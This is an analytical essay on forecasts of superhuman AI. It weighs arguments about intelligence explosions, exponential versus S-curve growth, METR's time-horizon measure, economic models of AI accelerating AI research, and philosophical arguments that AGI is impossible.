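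The best reply came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a believer who also thought Moore's law was useless for timing AI. He accused Aaronson of confusing ignorance of how to build AI with positive knowledge that it was a long way off. He wrote that heavier-than-air flight looked fifty years away or impossible both when it was a hundred years off and when it was five years off. Aaronson answered that he was guessing, not claiming knowledge. He also questioned the historical argument, because physicists in the 1930s quickly saw that an atomic bomb was feasible if a whole country became a uranium factory. Above all, he rejected Yudkowsky's idea of a "key" to AI. He thought AI was more like cancer, a problem with a million little keys that open doors onto more little keys.

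Another commenter, William Newman, disagreed and estimated a date for human-level AI. He thought a machine able to learn like a baby need be no more complicated than the Unix operating system, judging roughly by how many genes lay out a baby's brain. Software for such systems had usually followed affordable hardware by about ten years. If Moravec's estimate of the brain was correct, affordable hardware would appear in the next decade, and human-level AI by about 2028. The comparison with Unix is loose, because genes do not specify a brain the way a program specifies an operating system, but it does give a reason for his date.

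In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), Aaronson admitted that he should have thought more seriously about AI changing civilisation within a decade. In a 2009 podcast with Yudkowsky, he had called his uncertainty "in the exponent" and said that, for all he knew, superhuman AI might take thousands of years. But uncertainty that wide is a poor reason to ignore the near future. Suppose somebody in 2009 thought superhuman AI was equally likely to be 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, or 1,000 to 10,000 years away. They should then have given it a one in three chance of arriving within a century. If the uncertainty is spread evenly over the exponent, the chance by 2045 is nearly one in five.

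Aaronson changed his mind quickly once he saw the evidence, around the time of the pandemic, and took what became a two-year position at OpenAI to work on AI safety, but he did not adopt Kurzweil's method. He still found Kurzweil's date of 2045 absurdly precise, and even with hindsight he knew of no principle that would have let him predict what happened. He also pointed out that nobody had found a key. Progress had come from making neural networks bigger, which neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected, and nobody understood why it worked so well. (If so, AI had advanced a long way without the complete theory that Boden thought human-level AI would require.) He did not know whether the systems of 2023 would soon plateau.

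Aaronson withdrew his inference from "nobody knows" to "nothing much will change". He had put the burden of proof only on people who predicted a dramatic change. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord, a philosopher who thinks transformative AI is probably about a decade away, also warns against treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. After Aaronson's retraction, it is still respectable to hold that no date can be known, but that position no longer helps a skeptic justify planning as if the date were distant.

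### Superhuman machines without an explosion

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, accepts much more of the believers' forecast than Boden does. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) predicts superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years (2046 to 2056) but denies that it will run away. By a Singularity he means an intelligence explosion in which intelligence grows exponentially. He notes that this depends on how intelligence is measured, since exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but he assumes for the sake of argument that some reasonable scale exists. He then gives six arguments against such an explosion.

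The first argument is that greater speed does not necessarily bring greater intelligence. Silicon is faster than neurons, but Walsh, adapting an example from Vinge, argues that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He adds that human intelligence also takes years of experience and training. A believer can reply that the machine starts at human level. Aaronson granted that a person who thought ten thousand times faster than the rest of us would be "a pretty impressive fellow", and at that speed forty years of thinking would take about 35 hours. Physical experiments would still take as long as they do now, so research would not speed up by the same factor.

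Aaronson goes further than a skeptic might like, because he doubts that superhuman minds would be incomprehensible to us. He argues that every computer above a certain threshold can simulate every other, only more slowly, so we could follow such a mind in extreme slow motion. If he is right, much of the difference between a superhuman machine and a human-level one would be speed, and Walsh's dog is a poor analogy because it falls below the threshold.

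Walsh next disputes the idea that human intelligence is a tipping point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that machines would match people only briefly before surpassing them. Walsh answers that Copernicus and Darwin taught us not to think of ourselves as special, and that it is unclear whether machines would have to surpass the average person or the cleverest. Believers reply that people are special in one relevant way, since no other animal can design intelligence. Walsh calls this circular because it assumes that people are clever enough to build a machine that can start the explosion.

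The charge is fair against anyone who uses the argument to show that AGI will come. But Good's argument is only about what follows once people have built an ultraintelligent machine. Walsh expects superhuman machines, so he has granted most of what he accuses believers of assuming. His remaining objection is that a superhuman machine might still not be good enough to set off an intelligence explosion.

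One of Walsh's strongest arguments, in his view, is that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. Chalmers had written that if people produced AI by machine learning, they would probably soon improve the learning algorithm and get something more intelligent. Walsh asks why that should be likely. Deep learning had transformed speech recognition through more data and larger networks, but it was people who improved deep learning, with difficulty, and not the networks themselves. People also find it much easier to learn a new task than to learn how to learn, and average intelligence has risen only slowly over a century of IQ testing.

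The believers' best reply is that improving learning algorithms is an intellectual task AI researchers already do, so a machine that matched people at every intellectual task would match them at this one. Good's machine designs a successor rather than changing itself, just as people design computers without rewiring their own brains. After Sam Altman announced in July 2026 that the Singularity was under way, the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reported experts' answer that AI cannot yet learn on the run or make itself smarter. That is a reasonable objection to Altman, but a system that never learns on the run could still do much of the work of designing its successor.

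Diminishing returns are the most serious threat to an explosion, since a machine whose gains keep halving soon levels off. Walsh thought most AI systems had followed this pattern, with easy gains first and hard ones later. Research may also get harder as it advances, because the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves called this the "complexity brake".

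Chalmers had already answered that small differences in the ability to design things can make large differences to what gets designed, as when Alan Turing conceived the computer and the average person conceived nothing of importance. But Turing is only one example, and a favorable one. Believers can make a better reply with arithmetic. Suppose a machine starts at 100 points and first gains 50. If each later gain is half the one before, the machine levels off at 200. If each gain is only 10 percent smaller, it levels off at 600, and if each is 1 percent smaller, at 5,100. Gains that shrink at a constant rate guarantee a ceiling, but the ceiling can be high. Writers such as Theodore Modis and David Thorstad have based whole critiques on slowing growth.

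Walsh also suspects that intelligence has a limit. Physics sets some limits, such as the speed of light, and others emerge from complex systems. For example, primates with larger brains live in larger groups, and the pattern suggests that a person can keep up only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Walsh admits that there is no reason to think people are close to the limit on intelligence, but he sees little reason to think it must be far above them either. A believer can point out that the best human chess player was evidently below the limit for chess when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but nobody knows how far intelligence in general could exceed ours.

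The last of the six arguments is about computational complexity. No increase in speed will let an ordinary computer solve an undecidable problem, and the work needed for some solvable problems grows so quickly with their size that exponential progress barely helps. Naam makes the same objection to a fast takeoff. Suppose each extra item doubles the work a problem takes. A computer that can just manage 50 items will manage 90 after its speed doubles forty times, an increase of about a trillionfold. Dvorsky answered that massive parallelism could make up for a shortage of processing power, but in this example a million computers working together would add only about 20 items.

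A better reply is that nobody has shown designing a more intelligent machine to be a problem of this kind. Walsh concedes that much of AI works by finding good-enough solutions to problems that are intractable in the worst case. Human researchers face the same limits and improve AI anyway. Complexity theory therefore gives reason to think a superhuman machine would fail at some tasks, but not that it would stop improving soon after it overtook us.

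Individually, most of these arguments show that an explosion is not inevitable, but they give weaker support to Walsh's conclusion that it is improbable. To establish that, he would need to know how quickly returns diminish or where the ceiling lies, and he estimates neither.

Walsh has kept his forecast of superhuman AI and become a little more open to an early date. *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?* (Walsh, 2025) called it reasonable to suppose that AI will match and probably exceed human intelligence within our children's lifetime, and said that we should entertain the possibility of AGI in our own. The speed and scale of change surprised him most. People had never before made such massive bets on a single technology, he wrote, so investment was on a scale that Boden had not expected. Instead of repeating the six arguments as his reason for not worrying, he said that intelligent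 people overrate intelligence, that the real risk is power, and that one person's AGI would have to compete with everyone else's.

He repeated the point about power in a CNA commentary, *How would AI kill all humans?* (September 2026). He argued that a superintelligence that wanted to cover the planet with paperclip factories would need planning permission, and objectors would take it to court. He thought superintelligence was "still perhaps some distance away", because current models are very good at particular problems but not more intelligent than a person in all domains. But he added that readers might feel less optimistic given that AI had recently solved one of the seven most challenging known problems in mathematics.

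## Whether exponential trends support long-range prediction

Kurzweil's dates and the trump card that Boden complained of both assume that long-running exponential growth will continue for decades more, and that machine intelligence will grow with it. This assumption could fail if the growth stops, or if it continues in something other than intelligence.

### Exponential growth never reaches infinity

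An exponential such as 2^t is finite at every date. It is 1,024 at t = 10 and about 10³⁰ at t = 100. The hyperbola 1/(1 − t), by contrast, becomes infinite at t = 1. It starts at 1 when t = 0 and reaches 2 at t = 1/2, 4 at t = 3/4 and 8 at t = 7/8, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, reserves the word "singularity" for infinite change in finite time. On that definition, no exponential trend, including Moore's law, predicts a Singularity. Predicting one requires a reason for the doublings to come faster, such as Solomonoff's assumption that the researchers are AIs running on the hardware they improve. Hutter notes that if this assumption is right, Moore's law in a sense predicts its own breakdown, through acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

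A Singularity in the core sense doesn't require anything to become infinite, so exponential growth could still take machines far past human intelligence. But the curve alone gives no date for a Singularity, because no point on it is special. The "elbow" where growth appears to take off moves when the scale of the graph changes. The date depends on a threshold that the forecaster picks, such as Kurzweil's factor of a billion.

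Exponential growth can also be too slow for an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, calculates that intelligence growing by 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, that would take twenty years. In the hyperbolic model that Nick Bostrom published in 2014, the same increase takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite about three days later.

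People have fitted explosive curves to history before. The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) describe in *Making AI Inevitable* how, in 1904, the historian Henry Adams derived a law from the growth of coal extraction, extended it to human thought, and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Thorstad cites a 1960 model in which world population becomes infinite in 2026. Both years have now arrived, and neither prediction has come true. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but then its growth slowed, and by 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

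### Exponentials and S-curves

A logistic curve, the usual mathematical form of an S-curve, starts out as an exponential and bends towards a ceiling. If the matching exponential has the value E and the ceiling is L, the logistic has the value

E / (1 + E/L)

A logistic curve falls below an exponential by the same percentage as it has risen towards its ceiling, so at 1 percent of the ceiling it is 1 percent below. A quantity can therefore grow a hundredfold, from 0.1 percent of its ceiling to 10 percent, while staying within 10 percent of an exponential. By the time the exponential has doubled just over three more times, the logistic is at half its ceiling and 50 percent below the exponential. The early data fit a ceiling ten times the latest value almost as well as one ten thousand times that value.

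Kurzweil has argued about this for years with Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose work supplied much of the data in *The Singularity Is Near*. According to Fisher and Severini, Modis holds that anything that grows under competition meets a natural limit, and that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. That timing matters, because a ceiling that technology reaches in 2040 would prevent his Singularity and one that it reaches in 2400 would not.

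S-curves can mislead forecasters too. In 2005 Modis fitted one to the spread of the Internet and expected use to level off at around 72 percent. When Fisher and Severini wrote, about 92 percent of Americans were online and the share was still rising. Modis had called his forecast notional and warned that new data could change the curve. Even so, this should have been an easy case, because a share of the population cannot pass 100 percent. Nobody knows the corresponding maximum for intelligence. The failure doesn't help Kurzweil much either, because growth in Internet use did slow, and a share of 92 percent cannot double as exponential growth would require.

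### What is left of the trump card

In its boldest form, the argument believers consider decisive is that exponential advance has made past experience useless as a guide to the future. Taken literally, this argument defeats itself, because the evidence for exponential advance is past experience. If that experience is no longer a reliable guide, it can't support predictions based on the trend.

A careful believer claims only that the past rate of improvement in machines is a good guide to future machines, even though the abilities of past machines are not. This claim is consistent, and it has long held for the price of computing. But it is an ordinary extrapolation rather than a decisive argument, so a skeptic can ask what has kept the trend going and whether it measures the ability in dispute.

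The believers' best reply is that the trend has survived several changes of technology, which makes it better evidence than the growth of any one technology would be. Kurzweil lists five kinds of computing hardware, and the trend continued through all four changes from one kind to the next. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another success from the record so far, gives a 5/6 chance that the trend will survive the next change and a 5/8 chance that it will survive the next three. This is respectable support for a forecast about computing, though these figures are too high because Kurzweil chose a trend that he knew had lasted. Hutter repeats a warning from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber about this kind of data selection.

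Other trends have continued through several generations of technology and then stopped. Airspeed records rose through three or four generations of engine, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour because nobody wanted to pay for the next one. Scott Alexander, a writer on the believers' side, gives this example in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, but his main point is that people announce the top of an S-curve too early. United Nations demographers have repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters have repeatedly predicted the same for the growth of solar power.

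For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, which is to expect it to last about as long again as it already has. If the present era of AI began in 2019, we should expect it to last about seven more years, with a 22 percent chance of less than two. These figures come from a formula in which a trend of age a has an a/(a + b) chance of lasting at least b more years. The seven-year-old trend therefore has a 27 percent chance of lasting until 2045 and a 9 percent chance of lasting until 2100. If we start instead in 1900, with Kurzweil's trend in the price of computing, the chance of reaching 2045 is 87 percent. Because Lindy's law provides no way to choose the start date, it is a poor basis for a forecast about 2045, though it is a fair answer to someone who is sure that progress will stop next year.

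### Whether growing inputs produce growing intelligence

A trend may also continue only because people keep spending more on it, as the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues documented in 2020. Thorstad reports their findings that the research effort that went into each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that Moore's law held because the industry added enough people and money to compensate. Fisher and Severini add that, according to the same study, research productivity across the economy may be halving about every thirteen years. If so, maintaining today's pace in 2100 will take about fifty times today's research effort. Kurzweil's equations do not include any such decline.

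Thorstad uses these findings in a wider argument. He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, and disputes only that it would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to leave people far behind. He starts from the principle that extraordinary claims, meaning those that are improbable before anyone has looked at the evidence, require extraordinary evidence. This will not persuade believers who never found such growth improbable. Believers can also cite precedents. Hutter quotes the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every fifteen years in the industrial era. Two accelerations are weak evidence for a third, but they show that growth has sped up enormously before.

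Thorstad also compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish go first and each later one takes longer to catch. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. He allows that machines would cope better than people with a large stock of knowledge, but argues that they too would run short of easy discoveries.

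Believers can accept that ideas get harder to find and argue that more research effort will compensate. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with both features. Automating research creates two kinds of feedback: advances in one field help researchers in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research in other fields produces a singularity within six years. This is a counterexample to the claim that diminishing returns must prevent explosive growth, but the simulation starts from full automation of software research, which is a large part of what believers and skeptics disagree about.

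Thorstad uses the same productivity figures against Bostrom, who divides the effort that goes into improving a system by its "recalcitrance", the effort that one unit of improvement takes. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence (I) and recalcitrance is constant, then in suitable units

dI/dt = I

and growth is only exponential. Bostrom gets his explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which gives

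dI/dt = I²

The solution is the hyperbola 1/(1 − t). His evidence is that computing capacity doubled regularly under roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant, and that intelligence did not grow in step with computing capacity.

Thorstad's objection about effort is weaker than it looks. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-millionfold between 1971 and 2014, while the effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold. The effort per added transistor therefore fell steeply, though not quite as steeply as Bostrom assumed. If machines had done the research, and their output had grown in proportion to their transistors, the supply of effort would have grown far faster than the amount needed. Falling productivity slows research by people, whose numbers grow slowly, but it doesn't by itself rule out an intelligence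 explosion among machines. Thorstad needs his other objection, about intelligence, to do that.

Thorstad objects similarly to Chalmers's assumption that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Some of Alan Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Turing's example is therefore about design ability, and Thorstad doubts that the machines Turing designed had any design ability.

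Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Thorstad suggests that factories, mines and power supplies could be the slow parts. He is right that one bottleneck is enough to slow an explosion, but AI research at ten times its present speed would still do a decade's work in a year. Davidson and colleagues also find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

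Thorstad adds that the best transistors are only about ten atoms across, chips overheat, and new factories cost billions. These facts are strong evidence against extrapolating Moore's law, but weaker evidence against a Singularity in the core sense because, as Hutter argues, today's computers are so far from the ultimate physical limits that the world would change enormously before machines reached them. Hutter concedes that engineering difficulties may stop the process much earlier.

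Thorstad's most interesting argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

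Whether growth is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one at every level of play. A program that gains 400 points a decade multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by ten each decade, which is exponential growth. Thorstad asks believers to name a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially and supports their argument, and says that so far nobody has.

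### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, published a candidate in March 2025. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks, let an AI system attempt each task several times, and fit a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the system's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and α and β are numbers fitted to its results. The time horizon is the task length at which p is one-half, or 2^(α/β) minutes. For GPT-4, released in 2023, it is about four minutes. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the current set has 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. METR had no valid measurement for 29 percent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

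METR first reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gave a long-run doubling time of six to seven months and put recent growth at about sixfold in nine months, or one doubling every three and a half months. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) cites the trend as evidence that AI systems will take over AI research. He traces the horizon from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, which amounts to ten or eleven doublings in about four years.

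Thorstad could still answer that this growth is linear. METR's formula uses the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, so if difficulty rises in proportion to that logarithm, a horizon that doubles regularly means that ability rises linearly. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the horizon itself has grown exponentially.

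In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania thought that growth in AI time horizons was already levelling off. They fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading systems and put its steepest point at 6 June 2025. Their curve fitted better than METR's exponential, but they measured errors in units of time rather than as ratios, so the few longest horizons dominated the comparison. They conceded that data alone cannot rule out either curve.

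A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, so the preprint's curve, which was steepest in June 2025, left room for only one more doubling after that. By Clark's figures, the horizon doubled between GPT-5.2 in 2025 and Opus 4.6 in 2026 alone. FAI, an American think tank, noted that on the day the preprint appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that kept to the exponential trend. Alexander puts the paper first among his examples of S-curves predicted too early.

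This mistake doesn't undermine the paper's more elaborate argument. Ge and colleagues treat the horizon as the product of two technologies, each with its own S-curve: basic language models, and the later training that teaches a model to reason step by step. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last curve starts to flatten. This is Kurzweil's succession of technologies, except that the growth lasts only as long as researchers keep finding technologies to add. Ge and colleagues' model puts the midpoint of the reasoning curve in June 2026, a month after the graph that Nguyen and Fithian reproduce ends.

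METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. In January, it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and said it had few tasks longer than two hours. A forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, makes the same complaint about the interval for Opus 4.6, which is especially uncertain at the upper end. In March, METR (2026) reported that its results had become more sensitive to choices in the analysis, and that correcting one mistake had lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 20 percent. Even the older error bars, about a factor of two each way, are too wide for any single system's result to distinguish logistic from exponential growth until the logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling.

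Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the graph is too flawed to fix. He calculates that about three people supplied the successful times for each task, most of them recruited through METR's professional network. METR paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed that most would not win, so they had a reason to work slowly. In a separate comparison, engineers who knew METR's own code finished tasks 5 to 18 times faster than the hired testers. About a third of the tasks in the main collection have public solutions, which may have been in the AI systems' training data.

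Defenders of the graph usually reply that such errors shift the whole curve without changing its slope. If every human time were ten times too long, the trend would reach a given horizon 3.3 doublings later, a delay of about two years at one doubling every seven months. Witkin answers that the errors are probably unequal, because experts could finish the long tasks much sooner but could save hardly any time on the short ones. Suppose the one-minute tasks are right and the ten-hour tasks really take an hour. Growth from one minute to ten hours, or 9.2 doublings, would then really be growth from one minute to one hour, or 5.9 doublings, and the doubling time would be eleven months instead of seven. That would slow the exponential considerably without turning it into an S-curve. METR also acknowledges in its January note that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so it may have misjudged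 how much progress sped up in 2025.

The objection that the tasks are unrealistic is harder to answer. A computer scores them, they involve no other people, and a single mistake rarely causes failure. In METR's original study, no system succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half of the tasks. METR has also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a system to operate a computer by sight. The trend is good evidence of rapid progress on well-specified software work, but much weaker evidence about intelligence in general.

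METR extrapolates the trend to a horizon of one working month in 2030. In its January note, METR accepts a "good argument" that AGI would have an infinite horizon, in which case growth must at some point become faster than exponential. There is very little data on how much faster. In one prominent forecasting model, changing the assumption about this alone can move the predicted date of the first fully automated programmer between 2028 and 2050.

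### When AI speeds up AI research

The horizon has grown while its inputs were growing too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that the supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year and the staff of leading laboratories two- to threefold. At that rate, the supply of chips in 2045 would be about seven billion times today's. No ordinary budget will pay for that, so a forecast for 2045 cannot simply extend the present trend. Growth has to slow unless AI systems take over much of the research or earn enough to pay for it.

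Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI research could speed itself up. They consider a 1 percent gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms, with the numbers of researchers and chips held fixed. If that gain makes further improvements arrive less than 1 percent faster, growth slows toward zero. If they arrive exactly 1 percent faster, growth is exponential, and if they arrive more than 1 percent faster, growth accelerates. With fixed inputs, then, growth is exponential only at exactly 1 percent. The steady exponential trends of the past, including Moore's law, needed people to keep adding effort.

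The figures from Bloom and his colleagues imply that the effect is well below 1 percent in most industries. AI adds a second route, because better algorithms make systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the effects at each step. If a 1 percent gain in efficiency makes systems 0.5 percent more capable, and each 1 percent gain in capability speeds up improvement by 0.8 percent, the loop adds 0.4 percent to the rate of improvement.

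Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. They roughly estimate that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the gain per point has been about 9 percent, and it has been rising.

The gap is not large compared with the uncertainty. The 9 percent comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of the yearly improvement in AI algorithms as a whole, 3.5-fold and tenfold. Estimates for the first stage of training alone are lower, from 1.5-fold to threefold. In a July note about the work for METR (2026), two of these researchers called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They listed several reasons why an acceleration might not last,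 including shortages of data and computing power, but found none of them overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The speed of AI progress does not show whether self-improvement can accelerate on its own. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes self-improvement with a reproduction number, like the one used for an epidemic. If the number is 0.6, an initial gain of 10 leads to a further gain of 6, then 3.6, and so on, for a total that never passes 25. If it is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one. AI research could cross that threshold before anyone notices an acceleration. Progress can also be rapid below the threshold, for instance because companies are buying more chips.

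Even a self-sustaining acceleration might stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A system can quickly check whether code runs faster, so it might improve rapidly at such work. Its judgement in management or medicine, where good data are scarcer, might improve much more slowly. The acceleration could also be brief, ending when the parts of the research that AI cannot improve become the bottleneck. In either case, Good's loop would have started without producing a machine that surpasses people at everything.

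## What possibility in principle says about timing

None of these growth rates would matter if AGI were impossible. Only a proof of impossibility could establish that AGI will never arrive, because even the most pessimistic forecast leaves some chance of a surprise. Boden granted that AGI is possible in principle. Some philosophers and mathematicians do not, and one group of cognitive scientists accepts the principle but claims to have proved that the usual way of building AGI cannot work.

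### What a machine understands and what it can do

The philosopher John Searle published the most famous of these arguments, the Chinese room, in 1980. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes back fluent answers, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer also handles symbols by following rules, so Searle concluded that running a program, however good, is not enough for understanding.

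Philosophers still argue about whether Searle was right, but the Singularity doesn't depend on the answer. In Searle's story, the room answers as well as a Chinese speaker would, so the story sets no limit on what a machine could do. For this reason, Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour in his argument for the Singularity. Machines whose output looked superintelligent would transform the world whether or not they had minds. Good's loop doesn't require understanding either, since a chip design works or fails regardless of whether its designer understands it.

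Searle also held that only something with the causal powers of a brain can have a mind, and that a working model of a brain made of beer cans and windmills would merely appear to have one. Rapaport (2022), a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, asks in *Will AI Succeed?* what these causal powers are. Searle answers that they are the powers that produce perception, understanding, learning and so on. Rapaport finds this unhelpful, and he seems right, because the answer describes the powers only by the effects they were supposed to explain.

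### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas's 1961 argument concerns what computers can do rather than what they understand. It starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some true sentences unproved. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes Lucas's formulation, which adds that we can see these sentences are true. Gödel's sentence G roughly means "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it would have proved something false, so a consistent system cannot prove G, and G is therefore true. A computer running a fixed program is equivalent to a formal system. A mathematician can apparently see a truth that the computer cannot prove, so Lucas concluded that no such computer matches the mathematician.

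The weak point is the claim that "we can see" that G is true. The mathematician has shown only that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, and the system can prove that too. To assert G, she has to know that the system is consistent, and nobody could check this for a program complicated enough to reproduce a human mind. Gödel's theorem also covers only consistent systems, and mathematicians sometimes contradict themselves.

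The physicist Roger Penrose tried to close this gap. Let F be a system that contains every method of mathematical proof open to human beings, and suppose that I am F. Because I trust my own methods, I take both F and the larger system made by adding the statement "I am F" to be free of error. I can then see that the Gödel sentence of the larger system is true, although that system cannot prove it. But that larger system was supposed to include everything I can see, so I am not F. This version assumes that mathematicians can know that their methods never produce errors. A mathematician who only believes that her methods are mostly reliable cannot use it to conclude that she is not F.

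Even if an argument of this kind succeeded, it would not show that AGI will never arrive. Penrose thinks the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he accepts that the brain is still a mechanism. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a machine that uses the same processes. Nobody knows how to do that, so if Penrose were right, AGI would probably be much further off than most believers think.

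*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses Gödel's methods for a more modest purpose. It defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a scoring method and a budget. A claim to have built AGI that leaves these out is undefined rather than false. No system can certify itself as an AGI, which rules out any self-improvement scheme that depends on such a certificate. Good's loop doesn't depend on one, because a machine could test its successor on a list of design problems and keep it if it did better.

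### Whether mathematics can model a mind

Jobst Landgrebe, a computer scientist, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, claim much more. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Saba (2022), reviewing the book, called it perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
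2. To reproduce a system's behaviour on a computer, somebody therefore needs an adequate model of the system.
3. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
4. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially and for limited purposes.
5. Therefore no computer will reproduce human intelligence.

In another review, Simon (2023) says the argument depends on its fourth step. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend that step with the concept of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. These average 1.05, so the mean wealth of a large crowd of players grows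 by 5 percent a round. But one win and one loss turn $100 into $90. If everyone starts with $100, the mean after 100 rounds is about $13,000 because of a few very lucky players, while a typical player has 52 cents.

Machine learning fits a system to past examples, and its mathematical guarantees assume that future examples will come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the distribution keeps changing and good results on past data don't guarantee good results in the future.

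This shows that success is not guaranteed, but not that it is impossible. People also learn from the past in the same changing world, and no theorem guarantees that they will cope. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the brain can respond well to new situations without preparation, and that this is what they mean by intelligence. But they also describe themselves as strict materialists, so they accept that a physical organ does this. The gamble is also an awkward example for them, because it is non-ergodic but a program of a few lines can simulate it exactly. They admit that real complex systems are harder to simulate, so if computers cannot reproduce the mind, the reason must be something besides non-ergodicity.

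The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that nobody could obtain the equations and starting state for the roughly 10²⁶ particles involved. They add that even a perfect simulation would follow only one of a brain's possible histories and would not predict its surroundings. This last point doesn't weaken the argument, since human beings don't predict their surroundings either, and a machine that did everything one capable person can do would be a remarkable achievement. The point about particles is correct, but it is an objection only to copying a brain particle by particle.

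They then write that simulation could be possible in principle even if, as they believe, the necessary models can't be obtained in practice. This comes close to conceding that AGI is possible in principle. Their "never" is therefore a prediction about what humans will invent, and they say as much when they doubt that the human mind can create the mathematics required.

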